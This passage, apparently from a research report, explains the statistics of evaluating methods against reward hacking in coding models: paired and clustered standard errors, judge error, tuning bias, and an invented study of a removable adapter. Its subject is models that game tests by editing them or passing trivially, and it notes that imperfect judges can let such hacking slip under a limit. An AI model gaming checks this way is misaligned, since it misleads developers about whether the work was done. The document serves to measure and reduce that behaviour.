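If each run supplies both values, as in an on/off test, the standard error is

√[(*s*(A)² + *s*(B)² − 2ρ*s*(A)*s*(B))/*n*]

where ρ is the correlation between the two values across runs. Pairing helps when runs that score high in one state also score high in the other.

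On LeetCode, the eight GRAFT runs had an average hack rate of 39.6% with the toggle off (standard deviation 15.1) and 9.9% with it on (standard deviation 1.0). Ward and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two rates, so the table uses three assumed values.

| Assumed correlation | Standard error of the 29.7-point difference |
|---|---|
| 0 (same as the independent formula) | √[(228.0 + 1.0)/8] = 5.4 |
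| 0.5 | √[(228.0 + 1.0 − 15.1)/8] = 5.2 |
| 1 | √[(228.0 + 1.0 − 30.2)/8] = 5.0 |

Pairing barely helps here because nearly all the variation is in the off state. If both states had varied by 15.1 points with a correlation of 0.9, pairing would have cut the standard error from 7.6 to 2.4.

For eight paired runs, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors either way, rather than the 1.96 used for large samples. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the on/off contrast is 29.7 ± 12.2 points, or about 17 to 42.

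The multiplier grows quickly as the number of runs falls. Ward and colleagues ran ordinary training three times, and almost all the uncertainty in the with/without contrast comes from those runs, so the multiplier is about 4.3. On LeetCode, the standard error is at most 8.4 points, so the interval around the 53-point contrast runs from 17 to 89 points at its widest, which still excludes zero.

On HumanEval, by contrast, three ordinary runs can't rule out the possibility that GRAFT gives no benefit. The rate of trivially passing tests has a standard error of 9.4 points on its own, and the other kinds of hack could offset at most 1.1 of that. The standard error of the total is therefore at least 8.3, which makes the interval at least 28 ± 36 points. This calculation is rough, because it assumes that hack rates follow a normal distribution, and two of the three runs collapsed. With so few runs,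 the most useful thing to report is each run's result.

The choice of tasks adds uncertainty too. If both groups of models attempt the same *m* tasks, researchers can calculate the difference between the groups on each task and take the standard deviation of those differences, *s*(T). The approximate squared standard error is then

*s*(A)²/*n*(A) + *s*(B)²/*n*(B) + *s*(T)²/*m*

Suppose ordinary runs have a standard deviation of 8 points and deployed ones 2, with eight runs of each, and *s*(T) is 30 points over 400 tasks. The three terms are 8, 0.5 and 2.25, so the standard error is 3.3 points. Using ten times as many tasks would reduce it only to 3.0, while doubling the number of runs would reduce it to 2.5. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap is a more general method. It repeatedly draws random samples of both runs and test items, with replacement, and measures how much the result changes.

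### Ten answers to one question

Researchers often ask a model the same question several times. The answers aren't independent, because some questions lead to unwanted behavior much more often than others. If each question has *k* answers and the correlation between answers to the same question is *r*, the true standard error is about √[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] times the one calculated as if all answers were independent.

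For example, Riché and colleagues treated 480 answers to 48 questions as independent. Suppose 20% of the answers are misaligned. Assuming independence, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/480), or 1.8 percentage points. If the correlation *r* between answers to the same question is 0.3, the true standard error is 3.5 points. If all the answers to any one question are of the same kind, it is 5.8 points, because there are only 48 independent observations.

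The tests of hidden triggers used 40 answers per question, or 1,920 in all. With that many answers, the naive standard error would fall to 0.9 points, but if *r* = 0.3, the true standard error would fall only from 3.5 to 3.3. Adding new questions would have reduced the true standard error much more.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for these clustered standard errors. The clustered error was about three times the naive one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on another reading test. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered and paired errors. Ward and colleagues used a simple method to handle clustering in their Terminal Wrench tests, averaging the attempts at each task and using the variation among the 99 task averages.

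Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, since a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the standard error of a difference on HumanEval's 164 problems is about 4 points with this pairing, and 1 to 2 points if researchers also average repeated answers. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, is a poor way to gain precision because, as Miller points out, it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

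The judge that labels the outputs is another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, accounted for the variation that comes from the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. In applications to safety and ideology, standard errors that ignored this variation were 53–70% smaller than those that included it. Collecting more outputs doesn't reduce this error, because the same judge scores them all.

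A judge that makes mistakes also shifts the rates themselves:

judged rate = (share of hacks caught × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured difference between them shrinks by a fixed factor. For example, a judge that catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts would turn a true difference of 20 percentage points into 15.6. The bias is harder to predict if one model's hacks are subtler than the other's.

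A judge with consistent error rates can still be wrong about whether a model's hack rate is below an absolute limit. If the judge catches 60% of hacks and never raises a false alarm, a model that hacks on 1.3% of tasks appears to hack on about 0.8% and passes a 1% limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that adjusts the limit for the judge's error rates and allows for uncertainty in those rates.

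### Tuning one method harder than another

Researchers usually try several settings for a new method and keep the best. Suppose they try 20 settings, once each, that are all equally good, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best run will score about 9 points above average by chance. If the researchers run an equally good competing method only once, their own will seem about 9 points better.

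Selection can also favour the competing method. Riché and colleagues tried three strengths of KL regularization, which penalises a model for departing from its original behaviour on neutral text, and reported the best for each of their nine setups. KL regularization still did worst overall among the existing methods they compared. That finding is more convincing than it would have been with a single strength, because the selection favoured KL regularization.

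The measure used for tuning also matters. Ward and colleagues chose learning rates for their 8-billion-parameter model by the reward and the rate of monitor-flagged hacks, both of which a developer could observe. They didn't use the true hack rate, so they couldn't choose settings that happened to do well on the final outcome. They tuned most other settings on ordinary training, which if anything favours the baseline. But they ran inoculation prompting with the learning rate from ordinary training, without tuning it separately for that method, so some of GRAFT's advantage over inoculation prompting could come from unequal tuning.

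In a fair study, researchers try the same number of settings for each method, choose among them by the same rule, and retrain the chosen versions with new seeds. The report should state how many settings they tried for each method, including those they abandoned.

### A complete study of a removable adapter

In the invented example from the start of the report, a developer trains a coding model with a removable adapter that absorbs reward hacking. The developer wants to claim that this method beats ordinary training.

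The main estimand is the average hack rate after ordinary training minus the average rate for deployed models. It covers training runs from this starting model and new coding tasks whose tests the model can edit. The estimand applies to models that nobody fine-tunes later, and the developer restarts any run that collapses. The developer records these choices, the length of training and the planned analysis before the final runs begin.

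| Model | Usable runs | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None (tested twice) | The baseline, and a check for false differences |
| Ordinary training | 8 | The with/without contrast |
| Ordinary training with a reward penalty | 8 | The alternative the developer would probably use |
| Ordinary training with a spare adapter | 8 | The unprepared-toggle control, tested before and after removal |
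| Training with the absorbing adapter | 8 | The deployed models, and the same models with the toggle off |

Testing the control before and after removing an adapter separates the effect of the removal from the effect of training with two adapters. The published GRAFT results can't separate these effects. All the trained models share the same data, number of steps and tuning effort.

Testing the starting model twice should show no difference beyond chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model. The ordinary-training models provide the opposite check, since the test should find a difference there.

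The test set has 400 tasks from a different source than the training tasks, and each model attempts every task four times. The main test uses the system prompt that customers will get. The developer repeats the test on every model with a neutral prompt and with one that openly asks for hacks.

Each attempt counts as an honest solution, a hack or neither. Hidden tests check whether the code works, and two judge models, neither of them the monitor from training, look for hacks without being told which model wrote the code. People also label a random sample of attempts from each group to find out how many hacks the judges miss and whether this differs between groups.

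The developer sets three margins. The deployed models' hacking rate may be at most 2 percentage points above the starting model's, and their task success rate may be at most 3 points below that of the ordinary-training models. The measure must also beat the reward penalty by at least 5 points to justify its extra complexity.

A run has collapsed if its model scores at least 10 points lower than the starting model on a separate set of tasks without loopholes. The developer can check this during normal work, so they could realistically restart a collapsed run. A model that works well but still hacks after the adapter is removed hasn't collapsed, so its run counts as a failure of the method and stays in the average.

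With the standard deviations assumed earlier for ordinary and deployed runs, and similar assumptions for the other groups, the results might read as follows:

> Deployed models hacked on 4% of attempts, compared with 24% after ordinary training, a reduction of 20 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 27, eight usable runs per group). The highest rate in any deployed model was 8%. Deployed models hacked 9 points less than models trained with the reward penalty (1 to 17), which does not establish the 5-point advantage the plan required. Models with an unprepared adapter removed hacked on 20% of attempts, 16 points more than deployed models (10 to 22). Deployed models hacked 6 points less than the starting model (3 to 9), so they met the margin for being no worse. They solved 55% of tasks honestly, compared with 54% after ordinary training (difference 1 point, −2 to 4), and met the margin for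 usefulness. With the adapter attached, they hacked on 64% of attempts. The 60-point drop on removal (50 to 70) shows that the adapter contained most of the hacking, but does not measure the benefit to users. Three ordinary runs, two penalty runs, one control run and one run of the method collapsed. The collapsed ordinary models hacked on 70% of attempts and the collapsed model from the method on 2%. Including the collapsed runs would raise the main reduction to 33 points.

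The on/off contrast is the largest number, but it appears late in the report, alongside its interpretation. The developer can truthfully claim that the method beats ordinary training. It is still unclear whether the method is worth using instead of a reward penalty, and more runs of both would be the best way to find out.

An appendix should give every run's hack rate and solve rate, the results for the other prompts, the judges' error rates and all the settings tried. Readers who want to estimate a different quantity could then do so.

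This study needs 39 training runs, including the seven that collapsed. That is affordable for a small model. In the 2025 benchmark, even the runs that recorded activations cost about $60 each on rented hardware, so 39 would cost about $2,300. The whole benchmark cost $7,909, including $884 for the judge model, according to Manifund's *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*.

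### When the developer can afford only one large run

A developer with one large run can still support several of the claims in the first table. The smallest acceptable version has three parts.

The first is a thorough test of the large model. The developer runs it with the toggle on and off, and runs the starting model on the same prompts. This shows what the toggle does and whether the large model hacks more than the one it came from, and it can also show whether the deployed model meets an absolute limit. These results all concern one released model, so a large and varied set of prompts is enough, provided the intervals account for repeated answers.

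The second part is a small-scale version of the study, with at least five runs each of the method, ordinary training and the unprepared control. At $60 a run, the 15 runs would cost about $900. If the standard deviations were again 8 and 2 points, a 20-point reduction would have an interval of roughly 10 to 30 points, and accounting for the choice of tasks would widen it. The study could therefore detect a large benefit but not measure it well. The developer then has to argue that the benefit carries over to the large model. Repeating the comparison at a second size would strengthen that argument.

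The third part is a careful statement of the result. For the invented model, it could read: "Removing the adapter reduces this model's hack rate from 64% to 4%. In five pairs of smaller runs, the method reduced hacking by 20 points compared with ordinary training. We did not train a large model without the method." A headline based only on the first sentence would mislead readers about the benefit.

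Many developers can do better with little extra compute, because the most compute-intensive part of training often comes before the safety method. If the method applies only in a final stage of reinforcement learning, the developer can save the model before that stage and repeat the stage several times, with and without the method. These runs are true replicates for a claim about using the method on that model.

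If the budget allows only one extra run of that stage, it should be ordinary training. A single pair of runs is still weak evidence. With the same standard deviations, the difference between one ordinary run and one run of the method has a standard error of √(8² + 2²), or 8.2 points, so an observed difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The developer would have to use the standard deviations from the smaller models, because variability can't be estimated from one run of each kind.
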